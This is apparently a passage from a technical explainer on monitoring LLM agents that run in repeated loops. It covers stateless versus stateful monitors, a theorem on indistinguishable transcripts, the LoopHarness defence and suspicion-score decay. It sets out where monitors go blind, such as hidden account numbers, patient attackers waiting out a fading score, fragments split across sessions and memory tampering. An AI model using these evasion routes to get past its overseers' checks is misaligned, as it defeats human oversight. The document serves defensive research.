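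The separation matters because a free-form summary might list the user's request and the advertisement's instruction side by side, and a later check could mistake the instruction for a permission. Unlike a payment total calculated by a program, the record is still vulnerable to the monitor's own mistakes, because the model rewrites the permissions at every step and could carry an early error through the rest of the run.

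The monitor stopped 76.2% of the violations in 210 violating phone runs, most of them in apps it had not seen in training. The same 2-billion-parameter model without the special training stopped 64.5%. This comparison measures the effect of the training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the record contributed.

### Reducing the run to a risk level

Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor reduces the history to a few categories. It stores the most sensitive data the agent has read so far ($d$), the most powerful kind of tool it has used ($t$), and whether its actions can be undone ($r$). If the next action involves data of sensitivity $d'$ and a tool of power $t'$, the monitor updates the first two values by taking the maximum:

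$$d \leftarrow \max(d, d'), \qquad t \leftarrow \max(t, t').$$

These values can only rise, so an agent that has read a password file still counts 20 steps later as having seen passwords. Twelve fixed rules then convert the three values into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading sensitive data is enough for "mild", and sensitive data together with an irreversible network action means "violated".

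The monitor also estimates where the run is heading. From 285 training runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from each level to each other level in one step. An agent at "mild" stayed there 74% of the time, moved to "elevated" 13% of the time and went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. An agent at "elevated" moved to "violated" 7% of the time. The chance that a mild-risk agent commits a violation within two steps is therefore

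$$0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07 \approx 0.24.$$

The first term covers an immediate violation, the second a step at "mild" followed by a violation, and the third a step at "elevated" followed by a violation. The same calculation gives 46% within five steps. The model is a *Markov chain*, meaning that the next level depends only on the current one. The monitor uses separate probabilities for each type of task and raises an alarm when the chance of a violation in the next few steps passes a threshold.

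On the 72 test runs, this monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. The judge with three steps of context caught 57.9% of the violations and raised false alarms on 47.1% of the safe runs. The monitor's warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

Much of this success may come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs, every communication task ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling tasks, but only 3 to 4% of the system-administration and debugging tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori divided the runs so that the test set kept about the same proportions. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, regardless of what the agent did, would therefore match the risk model's rates, catching about 36 of the 38 violations with about 4 false alarms among the 34 safe runs.

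The scoring also favours the risk model. Most of the labels for whether a run was a violation came from fixed rules like those the monitor uses. These rules detect that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it removed the sensitive parts first. A judge that read a properly cleaned email and let it pass could therefore be marked wrong for a correct decision. Every violation involved a network tool, yet a simple filter that flagged every use of one scored only 44.7%, so late alarms apparently didn't count as detections. Haiku was also at a disadvantage because its task was to say whether the current action was a violation, while the monitor was designed to predict one. The experiment shows that a few stored values can support an early warning with little computation, but not how much better they are than a judge with the same information and task.

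### What a record leaves out

A record contains only what its designer chose to track. A reader can't tell from a total of payments that an agent disclosed too much about a customer, or from a list of recipients whether a message was misleading. Nagarajan and colleagues found that ledgers written without knowledge of the rule often missed violations that depended on the content of messages, since the writer had no reason to preserve the wording that later mattered.

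Existing logs may also lack the events needed for a record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers replayed agent logs through a monitor with rules about the order of events and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without these, the monitor cannot check a rule such as "no payment without a manager's approval in the last hour" and can do little more than flag every risky type of action. In the lineage experiment, losing part of the event record cut detections from 69 to 51. When the monitor blocked every action it lacked the records to assess, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finished fell to 76.7%.

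Some rules depend on facts that never appear in the run. If head office banned a supplier yesterday, a monitor with a perfect record of today's purchases will miss the problem unless it can also check the list of banned suppliers. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke such rules in 286 of 300 risky runs. When researchers added the organisation's general rules to the agents' instructions, but not the facts needed to apply them, the number fell to 122. These figures describe agents, but a monitor that relies only on the run lacks the same facts.

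Lineage tracking also misses influence that involves no copying. Suppose a scheduling agent is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. If it proposes 11 o'clock instead of 10 because one of her appointments is a confidential interview, the secret has affected the message, but none of it appears in the text, so the record contains no link to follow. A stricter monitor could treat everything the agent does after reading the calendar as affected by the secret, but it would block nearly every proposal, including harmless ones. Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor that sees only one run at a time can catch violations of this kind without raising false alarms.

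## Why does a monitor that starts afresh with each run miss a violation spread over several?

A monitor that starts afresh with each run can miss a violation for two reasons. Sometimes each run contains part of the evidence, but the monitor has discarded the earlier parts by the time the rest arrives. For example, a monitor that remembered the earlier transcripts could add up the office agent's three payments and detect that they broke the daily limit. In other loops, none of the transcripts contain the evidence, so remembering them wouldn't help. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about these loops. It is easy to mistake for a theorem about forgetting, and the first version of their paper encouraged that reading.

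### Transcripts that give nothing away

Suppose the agent may pay a supplier only into the bank account registered for that supplier. In one run the agent registers a new supplier's account, and in a later run it pays the supplier's invoice. To protect bank details, the software hides account numbers, so the monitor sees only "account registered" in one run and "invoice paid" in the other. The payment breaks the rule if it goes to a different account, but the monitor sees the same text whether or not the accounts match.

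Let $V_i$ stand for everything the monitor sees in iteration $i$: the request, the tool calls and their results, the permissions in force and any notes the agent recalls from memory. A monitor that keeps nothing between iterations is a function $M_i$ that turns $V_i$ into 1 (alarm) or 0 (no alarm). The theorem compares harmful loops (a) with innocent loops (b) that have the same stated goal and run for up to $N$ iterations. Its condition is

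$$\mathcal{L}_a(V_1, \ldots, V_N) = \mathcal{L}_b(V_1, \ldots, V_N),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the joint distribution, meaning how often each complete sequence of transcripts occurs. Under this condition, the monitor's true-positive rate over the whole loop equals its false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR}_N = \Pr\nolimits_a(\text{at least one alarm}) = \Pr\nolimits_b(\text{at least one alarm}) = \text{FPR}_N.$$

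The monitor's true-positive rate is how often harmful loops produce a sequence of transcripts on which it raises at least one alarm, and its false-positive rate is how often innocent loops do. By assumption, each sequence is equally common in both kinds of loop, so the two rates are equal. This doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its verdicts, so a more capable model would do no better. Random choices by the monitor don't help either, as long as they are related to the transcripts in the same way in both kinds of loop.

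If 10 of 100 nights are again harmful and the transcripts meet the condition, a monitor that raises an alarm on 20% of nights will on average flag 2 of the harmful nights and 18 of the 90 innocent ones. To catch 9 of the 10 harmful nights, it has to flag 81 innocent ones. At either setting, one alarm in ten is correct, the same as if the company picked nights at random.

### Remembering the same transcripts

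The proof doesn't rely on the monitor forgetting earlier runs. The same argument would hold if each verdict could depend on all the transcripts so far, $V_1, \ldots, V_i$. In the supplier case, a monitor with a perfect memory would have one transcript reading "account registered" and another "invoice paid", and it still could not tell whether the accounts matched. The proof also doesn't rely on the harm being split over several runs, although the formal definition requires at least two.

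The monitor needs evidence from outside the transcripts, such as the bank's record of both account numbers. The other half of the theorem covers this case. If some known check on that evidence is positive in every harmful loop and in no innocent one, a monitor that keeps the evidence and uses the check has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero.

This half nearly restates its own assumption that the check makes no mistakes. In practice, the hard part is getting a record that supports such a check. Wu and colleagues add that the check must use facts available while the loop is running, not the researchers' knowledge of which loops were harmful. To prevent the payment, it must also run before the money leaves. Their defence keeps such records, including which requests it refused and which permissions people later gave.

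### When the account numbers are visible

Now suppose the software stops hiding the account numbers. Each run shows account 0 or account 1 with equal chance. Innocent loops show the same number twice, and harmful loops show two different numbers. One monitor keeps no record of the first run and raises an alarm whenever it sees a 1. Another stores the first number and compares it with the second.

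| Loop | First run | Second run | Forgetful monitor | Comparing monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 0 | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| Innocent | 1 | 1 | Alarm | Silent |
| Harmful | 0 | 1 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Harmful | 1 | 0 | Alarm | Alarm |

The monitor that starts afresh with each run catches every harmful loop but also flags half of the harmless ones. The monitor that compares runs makes no errors using the same transcripts, so in this case remembering earlier runs is enough to remove the false alarms.

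The theorem does not apply to this example because it requires whole sequences to have the same distribution in harmful and innocent loops. A single run shows 0 or 1 with equal chance in either kind of loop, but the pairs of runs have different distributions.

No forgetful monitor can do better here than a gap of 50 percentage points between the two rates. Let $s_i(v)$ be the chance that the monitor stays silent in run $i$ when it sees the number $v$. Averaging over the rows of the table gives

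$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(s_1(0) - s_1(1)\big)\big(s_2(0) - s_2(1)\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

On 100 nights, 10 of them harmful, the monitor that alarms on every 1 would raise 10 correct alarms and about 45 false ones. About 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 10% for nights picked at random, so it is a poor monitor but provides some information.

A monitor without memory can match the comparing monitor if the agent's memory supplies the missing information. Suppose the agent, before paying the invoice, recalls its own note that the supplier registered account 0. The monitor then sees both the note and the payment to account 1 in the second run. Wu and colleagues therefore say that resetting the monitor does not by itself imply the theorem's condition. Relying on the agent's memory would be risky, however, because the agent has to recall the right note at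 the right moment, and the attacker they consider can get text into that memory through the loop's own summaries.

### What the first version claimed

Wu and colleagues stated the result more broadly in the abstract of their first version. They wrote that when the evidence of an attack is spread over several iterations, every single-run monitor has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, while a monitor that keeps state across iterations perfectly separates attacks from non-attacks. DAIR.AI Academy, a teaching site that summarises AI papers, repeated this claim in its August 2026 notes on the paper and called single-run monitors "provably useless".

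A forgetful monitor does not always fail completely when the evidence is spread over several runs. In the example with visible account numbers, the evidence is spread over two runs, and the monitor's rates are 100% and 50%. Keeping every transcript is also not always enough, since a monitor that does so still cannot separate the two kinds of loop in the example with hidden numbers.

The error came from an earlier version of the proof, which assumed only that each run, taken alone, has the same distribution in harmful and innocent loops. It follows that the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm on any given run in either kind of loop. But the proof then treated alarms on different runs as independent to calculate the chance of at least one alarm in the whole loop. If the chance of an alarm on one run is $q$, this gives $1-(1-q)^s$ for a loop of $s$ runs.

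For the monitor that alarms on every 1, $q$ is one half and $s$ is two, so the formula gives 75% for both harmful and innocent loops. The correct figures are 100% for harmful loops and 50% for innocent ones. The alarms are not independent, because the second number depends on the first, and harmful and innocent loops differ only in how it depends on it.

The later version requires the complete sequences to match, so it no longer needs independence. The abstract now attributes the equal rates to "jointly indistinguishable inner observations". This theorem is correct but narrower, and it no longer supports the conclusion that a company should simply let its monitor remember more. Memory is enough for some violations, but for others the company has to connect the monitor to another source of records.

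### How often do harmful and innocent loops look the same?

An exact match is a strict condition because it covers every run in the loop, including the one where the harm happens. Even the harmful action has to look like ordinary work. If the transcript of the payment differed even slightly from that of an innocent payment, the two rates could differ.

A small difference, though, helps the monitor only a little. Suppose 5% of harmful loops leave an unmistakable trace, and the other 95% have exactly the same distribution as innocent loops. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 10% can then catch at most

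$$0.95 \times 10\% + 5\% = 14.5\%$$

of harmful loops. The theorem is therefore still a useful guide when the match is close but not perfect.

One experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to this situation. They built 1,000 harmful loops of ten iterations from ordinary tool-use tasks, and gave each a harmless twin with the same target task. Each pair differed only in a record outside that task, such as whether someone had issued an approval before or after the company refused the request. With a single-run defence, 97.6% of the harmful loops ended in a violation, the same share as with no defence. The agent also completed the target task in 97.3% of the harmless twins. The defence therefore stopped almost no loops of either kind, as would a monitor that rarely raised alarms and did so at the same rate for harmful and harmless loops.

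This result comes partly from the test's design, because the researchers built the loops so that a single-run monitor would lack the decisive evidence. The loops also mix the two reasons for failure. In one of the five kinds, a completed job comes back and the agent repeats it. Each run looks normal, but the same job appears twice in the transcripts, so a list of finished jobs would catch the repeat. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, which happened because the defence kept no record of earlier runs.

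Other attacks in the study also fall outside the theorem. In one, harmless-looking pieces enter the agent's memory in separate iterations and become harmful only in combination. Wu and colleagues do not claim that this attack meets the theorem's condition, although it sounds like what the theorem describes. The agent may recall the pieces together when it finally acts, and even a monitor without memory could then see the combination.

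### Many chances to fail

A loop also adds risk when each run does contain evidence and the monitor usually catches it. The next iteration may repeat the attack, and a monitor that starts afresh has no record that it just refused the same request.

Wu and colleagues put a lower bound on this risk. Suppose that in every iteration, whatever has happened before, the chance of an unauthorised irreversible action is at least $\varepsilon$, and that nothing stops the loop. The chance of getting through any further iteration safely is then at most $1-\varepsilon$. Multiplying these chances over $n$ iterations gives

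$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ iterations}) \ge 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the bound is 48.7% after 13 iterations and 51.2% after 14. The expected number of iterations with a failure is at least $\varepsilon n$, so a loop of 200 iterations would have at least ten such iterations on average.

The bound requires the 5% minimum to hold whatever happened in earlier iterations, though failures in different iterations need not be independent. An attack that has failed 13 times must still have at least a 5% chance of succeeding on the 14th attempt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for a fixed rule, which refuses the same request every time.

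A company cannot tell from a monitor's overall success rate whether the monitor's mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose two monitors each block 95 of 100 different attacks on the first attempt. If one monitor's mistakes are random, each new attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and after 20 attempts at each attack, about 64 of the attacks will have succeeded at least once. The other monitor always misses the same five attacks, so the number stays at five however many times each attack is repeated. Both monitors would get the same score on a benchmark that tries each attack once.

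### The measured curve

To see how risk grows with loop length, Wu and colleagues built 97 sets of tasks from a part of the benchmark they had not used for tuning. They added each of five kinds of attack to each set, which gave 485 attacked loops at each length of 5, 10 and 20 iterations. The attacks included requests with a false origin, untrusted notes relabelled as company policy, and work that gradually went beyond the user's goal.

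The agent was DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. The single-run defence cleaned the agent's inputs, judged its tool calls with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, limited its permissions and undid steps after a confirmed attack. A loop counted as compromised if marker text that the researchers had planted appeared in an irreversible action. These attacks left evidence inside the runs, so the experiment tests the effect of repeated chances rather than the theorem about matching transcripts.

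The table compares the measured shares with two curves that assume a constant chance of failure per iteration. One assumes 5% and the other 0.59%, the value that fits the result at five iterations. The last two rows give the average number of irreversible actions that the test's rules counted as risky.

| | 5 iterations | 10 iterations | 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised loops, single-run defence | 2.9% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
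| Constant chance of 0.59% per iteration | 2.9% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Constant chance of 5% per iteration | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| Risky irreversible actions per loop, single-run defence | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.109 |
| Risky irreversible actions per loop, no defence | 1.63 | 3.07 | 5.79 |

Up to ten iterations, the measured share of compromised loops grows about as fast as it would if every iteration carried the same risk. It then stops growing, and by 20 iterations it is little more than half the predicted 11.1%. With the loop-level defence that Wu and colleagues propose, no loop was compromised at any length.

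The timing of the failures largely explains the plateau. In the loops of 20 iterations, attacks succeeded only in the third and eighth iterations. The percentages correspond to about 14 loops in the third and 16 more in the eighth. If attacks were equally likely to succeed in any iteration, 30 successes would be very unlikely to fall in only two of the 20. The timing probably depends on where the test placed its attacks or the actions that could complete them. After the eighth iteration, a longer loop added work but apparently no new opportunity for an attack.

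Chance also had little effect on the test, because the researchers ran the models at temperature zero, which makes their replies nearly repeatable, and reused a stored reply whenever a request was identical. The defence would therefore usually block a request again if it had blocked it before. Its false alarms were just as consistent. In the ten-iteration test, the defence blocked at least one task in 20 of the 97 innocent loops, and two recurring tasks accounted for all 20.

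The flat part of the curve is therefore weak evidence that long loops are safe. An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal gets a new chance every time, and a deployed model that samples its replies may answer even the same request differently. But the experiment also does not show that the chance of failure stays above some minimum in such conditions, so it gives no value of $\varepsilon$ for the formula.

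The numbers are also small. All 30 compromised loops could come from a single kind of attack, or from as few as six of the 97 task sets. The researchers used one random seed and one assignment of models, and the rise from 14 to 30 loops depends on what happened in one iteration.

The share of compromised loops also counts each loop only once, however much damage follows. Without any defence, the average number of risky irreversible actions per loop rose almost in proportion to the loop's length, from 1.63 to 5.79. With the single-run defence, the average was far lower but still rose by a third between 10 and 20 iterations, from 0.082 to 0.109, while the share of compromised loops stayed at 6.2%.

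## What must a monitor remember between runs, and for how long?

Between runs, a monitor should keep records of which requests it refused, who approved what and when, which jobs are finished, and how many irreversible actions the agent has taken. A company can easily keep these records for the whole loop. Deciding how long a suspicion should last is harder. If suspicion fades with time, an attacker can wait it out, but if it never fades, one mistaken or planted warning can block legitimate work for the rest of the loop.

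The most detailed answer so far is LoopHarness, a loop-level defence proposed by Wu and colleagues. It wraps around a single-run defence from *SafeHarness* (2026), which tracks how many of the agent's last 20 actions broke a constraint or looked like an attack. When the share passes 30%, a language model examines every later action in the run, but none of this carries over to the next run. LoopHarness leaves this defence unchanged and adds five components whose records last for the whole loop.

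### The records around each run

LoopHarness begins every iteration by checking the agent's saved memory for tampering. Each entry $e_j$ carries a code $h_j$, computed with a secret key $k$ from the entry, its position and the previous entry's code:

$$h_j = \text{HMAC}_k(j,\ e_j,\ h_{j-1}).$$

Only someone with the key can produce a valid code, so the next check will detect any edit to an old entry. Cutting entries off the end would leave the remaining codes valid, so LoopHarness also saves checkpoints with the length of the log and the monitor's counters. This *memory guard* also records how far to trust each entry. Trust can fall automatically but can rise only with a signed authorisation, so an agent can't pass off an outsider's email as company policy by copying it into its notes under a new label.

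New work must then pass *admission*. A job must fall within the scope of the goal, and it can't be given more trust than its channel justifies. One condition depends on earlier iterations, because a job that the monitor refused may return only with an authorisation issued after the refusal. The authorisation must be a single signed record covering both the action and its destination. Otherwise the agent could combine permission to make a payment with an account number from another approval.

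Each admitted job still runs under the single-run defence. Afterwards, an *arbiter* decides whether to accept the results. It applies fixed rules to the record, which can detect problems such as a reported outcome that contradicts what the tools did. It may also call a language model for a verdict, at most once per iteration, and the more expensive reviews must use a different model from the agent's. Only accepted results enter memory, and any detection halts the loop. Because the arbiter runs after the job, it can't reverse a payment, but it can keep a bad result from influencing the next iteration.

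The *governor* counts suspicious irreversible actions and halts the loop when the count reaches a set limit. An action counts if it fails the authorisation rules or comes with evidence of an attack. Ordinary approved payments don't count, because otherwise a busy night would look like an agent out of control. The governor also limits how often the agent may complete the same job. If the memory guard restores an older copy of the notes after tampering, the governor's counters keep their current values.

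The fifth component is a suspicion score, which requires deciding how long to remember. A monitor must also decide how much of the earlier text to keep and what to keep with it.

### Keeping the source with the text

Saved notes can lose the record of where their contents came from. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes how a claim of authorisation can pass from one agent to the next without the caveat that nobody verified it. When the caveat was lost, safety monitors approved risky actions much more often, and the problem persisted when agents summarised or compressed their memory. Textual repairs worked for some models but not others, and sometimes caused too many refusals. The paper recommends storing "unverified" as a separate field attached to the claim and checking after every hand-off that the field is still there.

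*Kairos* (2026) extends the cautious rule of lineage tracking across runs, for memory as well as files. If an agent writes a note after reading an outsider's email, the note keeps the outsider's label when a later run opens it.

A monitor may do worse with all the text from past sessions than with a selection of it. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor on 26 attacks spread over many sessions and on 28 innocent histories. Another model had reworded the attacks to make each session look harmless, but this fully worked for only 14 of the 26.

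| What the monitor read | Attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 14 | 12 |
| Every message, in order | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 19 | 3 |

The full log fitted into the model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the attacks the model missed. This agrees with the earlier finding that judges do badly on long logs. However, the monitor with ranked memory caught only six more attacks, and it also had a different prompt. Ranking also doesn't suit every record, because if a monitor drops one payment that looks unremarkable, the night's total is wrong.

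### What raises the suspicion score

At the end of iteration $i$, LoopHarness takes the strongest evidence of an attack from that iteration, $r_i$, and updates the score $\Xi$:

$$\Xi_i = \max(r_i,\ \gamma_i\,\Xi_{i-1}).$$

The discount $\gamma_i$ normally lies between 0 and 1, so old evidence fades a little in each iteration. Once the monitor finds that someone has broken one of the loop's own rules, such as by resubmitting a refused job without new approval, $\gamma_i$ becomes 1 and stays there, so the score is *latched* and can only rise. A high score alone doesn't cause latching.

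The score affects later work in two ways. The governor takes away tool permissions in steps as it rises, and some jobs have a threshold above which they may not run. Wu and colleagues therefore keep two quantities out of it that a designer might be tempted to include:

- The impact of an action. An approved payment of 50,000 dollars deserves a careful check, but it isn't evidence of an attack. If it raised a latched score to 0.6, every later job with a threshold of 0.5 would stop because the company had paid a large bill.
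- The verifier's doubt. A model that is unsure about an action, or temporarily unavailable, has found nothing against the agent.

Both can trigger a closer review in the current iteration, but neither carries over to the next. Evidence that does carry over includes tampered memory, an unauthorised irreversible action, and a confirmed attack during a run.

Wu and colleagues say that a rule can decide the findings that latch the score. But their list includes a confirmed attack inside a run, which appears to depend on a model's diagnosis, so a model's mistake might also latch the score.

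### Why a fading score fails

Suppose the monitor finds evidence that raises its score to 0.8, and a sensitive job may run only while the score is below 0.5. If the monitor multiplies the score by a fixed 0.7 at each iteration and finds no further evidence, the score falls to 0.56 after one iteration and to 0.392 after two. The job can then run again, although nobody has investigated the warning.

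In general, evidence of strength $\rho$ keeps a gate with threshold $\theta$ closed until iteration

$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(\rho/\theta)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1$$

after the warning. Here $k^* = 2$. A discount of 0.9 would make it 5, and 0.99 would make it 47, but the wait never depends on how long the loop runs. Weaker evidence does worse. With a discount of 0.7, any evidence below $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$ has no effect after a single quiet iteration, just as if the monitor had no memory.

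If a loop runs for 200 iterations and a warning comes at the tenth, a monitor without memory would leave the gate open for all 190 remaining iterations. The fading score would leave it open for 189 of them, and a latched score would keep it closed for all 190.

Wu and colleagues tested this with the same numbers on 200 sets of ordinary benchmark tasks, each arranged as a ten-iteration loop. A warning of 0.8 came early, followed by one, two or four quiet iterations and then the gated job. They changed only the rule for updating the score. The table shows how often the agent completed the gated job despite the warning.

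| Quiet iterations | No memory | Fading score | Latched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

The rates are below 100% because the agent sometimes failed at the job itself. In matching loops without a warning, it completed the job 95.5–97.5% of the time under every rule.

The researchers chose the strength of the warning, the threshold and the gaps, so the arithmetic almost entirely determined the outcome. The job itself was harmless and counted as a violation only because it ran after the warning. The test therefore confirms that the software follows the formula and that no other part of LoopHarness compensates for the fading, but it does not show how often real attackers would wait.

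LoopHarness still has this weakness when an attack produces strong evidence but breaks none of the rules that latch the score, because that evidence fades as before. A patient attacker would therefore try to avoid breaking those rules, even if its actions looked suspicious.

### When forgetting is the better choice

Other designers deliberately let suspicion expire. Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes a security layer for agents that adds up risk within a conversation or session. As the total rises, the layer first warns the agent, then blocks dangerous tools, and then stops the agent from creating subagents. Every risk entry has an expiry time, and the layer clears a session's state when the session ends. Li treats risk as temporary so that stale signals don't restrict an agent forever.

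Evidence from ordinary computer security supports Li's concern. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the security logs of a large company, where each person, device or service has a risk score that halves after a fixed time. When Canale raised this half-life from 1 hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. With false alarms limited to ten a day, the share of attacks the system found fell from 56% to 33%. Under the longer half-life, harmless oddities built up in the scores faster than signs of attack did. Canale recommends using a separate detector for slow attacks rather than a longer half-life for everything.

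These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' findings because the signals differ. In Canale's logs, a typical signal is someone opening a file for the first time, which innocent people do every day. A refused job that comes back without new approval is much rarer in innocent work. It seems sensible to let weak signals fade and keep only those that are almost never false.

Even very reliable signals can latch the score by mistake in long loops. If each innocent iteration had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, about 18% of innocent 200-iteration loops would latch. LoopHarness blocked no tasks in 97 innocent loops of ten iterations, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 0.1% per iteration.

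Canale's system also differs in how it combines signals. When a signal of weight $w$ arrives, a basic version updates the risk $r$ by

$$r \leftarrow 1 - (1-r)(1-w),$$

so three signals of 0.3 in quick succession give a risk of about 0.66. LoopHarness takes the maximum, which would remain at 0.3 however many such signals arrived. Its score remembers the strongest warning but never adds up weak ones. An attack that left only faint traces in each run would therefore stay below the threshold even with a latched score.

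Adding signals up can raise many more false alarms. In Canale's simulation, taking the maximum signal found 16% of attacks with about one false alarm a day, while adding signals up found 62% with 290 false alarms a day. Giving less weight to signals that fire often cut the false alarms to 30 a day and still found 62% of attacks.

### A limit on the damage

Keeping the score high reduces an attacker's opportunities, but it doesn't limit how much damage an attack can do. For this, Wu and colleagues use the governor's budget and the arbiter. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected number of unauthorised commits in a loop of any length is at most

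$$B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta}.$$

Here $B$ is the governor's budget, and $m$ is the most commits the agent can make in one iteration. The minimum detection rate, $\delta$, is the lowest chance, whatever has happened before, that the arbiter catches an iteration with an unauthorised commit that passed the authorisation rules.

With $B = 3$, $m = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the governor halts the loop once it has counted three suspicious commits, so the count is at most two when the loop continues. Two more commits may go through before the next check, for a total of four, or $B + m - 1$.

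The other term covers unauthorised commits that the rules accept. When an iteration contains one, the arbiter has at least a 50% chance of catching it, so on average there are at most two such iterations, including the one it catches. Each can contain up to two commits, so this term adds four to the bound, bringing it to eight whether the loop runs for 20 iterations or 20,000.

The limit of four commits that fail the rules holds in every loop, not just on average, and needs neither a language model nor the latched score. It would hold even if the attacker controlled the arbiter's model. It does require that every irreversible action pass through one gate and that nobody be able to lower the governor's counter.

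The $m/\delta$ term uses an assumed value for the detection rate $\delta$, which nobody has measured. If $\delta$ were 5% instead of 50%, the term would rise from 4 to 40. Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness against attacks adapted to it, and in the least favourable variant it countered 50.8% of attempts. They say this figure is not an estimate of $\delta$, because it covers all kinds of attempts, not only unauthorised commits that the rules accept. The term is also an average, so some loops will exceed it. In the worked example, the bound allows up to a 12.5% chance of eight or more accepted unauthorised commits.

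Commits that pass the rules comply with the policy the company wrote, but not necessarily with what it intended. If the policy allows payments to any registered supplier, the rules will accept a payment to one who delivered nothing. The company can move that case from the arbiter's judgement to the governor's count by narrowing the policy, for example by requiring a delivery note. The bound is also on the number of actions, not the amount of money, so one bad transfer could empty the account.

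### Removing one component at a time

Wu and colleagues built five kinds of attack, each aimed at one component of LoopHarness, to find out what each one contributes. They ran 200 loops of each kind of attack with the full LoopHarness and again with the targeted component removed.

| Component removed | Violation it should prevent | Full LoopHarness | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | A refused job returns with no new authorisation | 0.0% | 97.5% |
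| Memory guard | The agent relies on a policy that someone altered after a crash | 0.0% | 96.0% |
| Arbiter | The reported outcome contradicts what the tools did | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Suspicion score | A gated job runs some time after a warning | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Governor | The agent repeats a finished job | 0.5% | 97.0% |

The differences are so large because of how the attacks were designed. If only one component checks whether a refused job has new approval, removing it will let almost every such job through. The table shows that each component catches violations the others miss, but not whether these five violations are the ones that matter in practice.

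The researchers predicted that removing the governor would affect only repeated jobs, but violations of the risk gate also rose from 0.0% to 97.0%. Removing the governor left the score in place but took away the component that acts on it.

In another variant, the arbiter used the same model as the agent. The overall violation rate stayed at 0.1%, probably because fixed rules were enough to stop most of these attacks. But the agent completed only 92.9% of the innocent target jobs, down from 96.9%, mostly because the arbiter raised false alarms and halted the loop before the agent reached them. In this test, using a different model for the arbiter improved task completion more than safety.

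Like the test of loop length, these experiments used one random seed and one assignment of models. The 200 tasks also overlap with those used to tune the system, so the results don't measure how well LoopHarness would handle new kinds of work.

### The price of a suspicion that never fades

An attacker who can't get a payment past LoopHarness can use it to stop the office's work. Wu and colleagues tested this with an attacker who aimed only to latch the score. No loop protected by LoopHarness completed all its tasks, while every loop with only the single-run defence did. The agent may still have done some of the work, since the measure counts a loop as a failure if the defence blocks even one task.

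The operator is alerted only when the governor forces a halt, which it never did in these loops. The warning was presumably strong enough to block some jobs but too weak to stop the loop. A company could find work undone the next morning and, without an alert, not know why.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a loop needs an authenticated way to clear a suspicion, limited to the work that the suspicion concerns, but they did not build one. Researchers who track the origin of data have dealt with a similar problem, because their labels also can only become more restrictive. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an agent that reads an untrusted web page becomes untrusted itself and may lose the right to update the company's database. They prove that nothing the agent reads afterwards can restore that right.

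When the system blocks an action, it lists what would make the action acceptable, such as a manager's approval. It also lets the agent open a web page in a temporary branch that returns only a few fields in a fixed format, so the main agent never reads the page itself. With both features, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of a set of office tasks. It completed 35.0% without the lists of remedies and 56.5% without the branches. No attack succeeded in any of these conditions, so the features increased task completion with no measured loss of safety.

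An approval in this system covers one exact action and doesn't change the label. *Agent libOS* (2026) uses a similar human release, which works only once, has a deadline, and can't be passed to another agent. In the office, a manager could approve one payment to one account while the suspicion score stayed at 0.8, and the next gated payment would need its own approval. An attacker who tricked the manager into approving a payment would get only that payment. But after a false alarm, someone would have to approve every gated job for the rest of the night.

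Removing the suspicion itself would avoid this, but it is riskier. *Causality Laundering* (2026) treats how to restore trust safely as an open problem. Whatever restores it must be outside the language model and resist manipulation, and the paper suggests tying each decision to specific data and keeping a record for audit. LoopHarness's single score would make this awkward, because the score is a maximum and doesn't show which incident produced it. If a manager cleared one incident, the monitor would have to recalculate the score from the others, so it would also need to keep a list of incidents.

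People also make this kind of decision poorly when they face it often. In the experiment Anthropic commissioned, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A system that asked for clearance after every odd event would soon get approvals nobody had thought about. Requests need to be rare, and someone has to be available to answer them. For an office agent working overnight, the company must either pay someone to be on call or let the gated jobs wait until morning.

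## Which violations show only when separate runs are compared?

Some violations show only when someone compares several runs, because even a complete record of one run or one loop contains no evidence of them. For example, an assistant's answers may depend on information it has no permission to use. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but the pattern across them reveals the information. Someone may also split a harmful project among several user accounts so that each conversation looks innocent.

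To catch the assistant, someone usually has to create a second run for comparison, because none exists. When misuse is spread across accounts, all the runs already exist, but the monitor has to find the related ones among far more innocent traffic.

### An offer that depends on a secret

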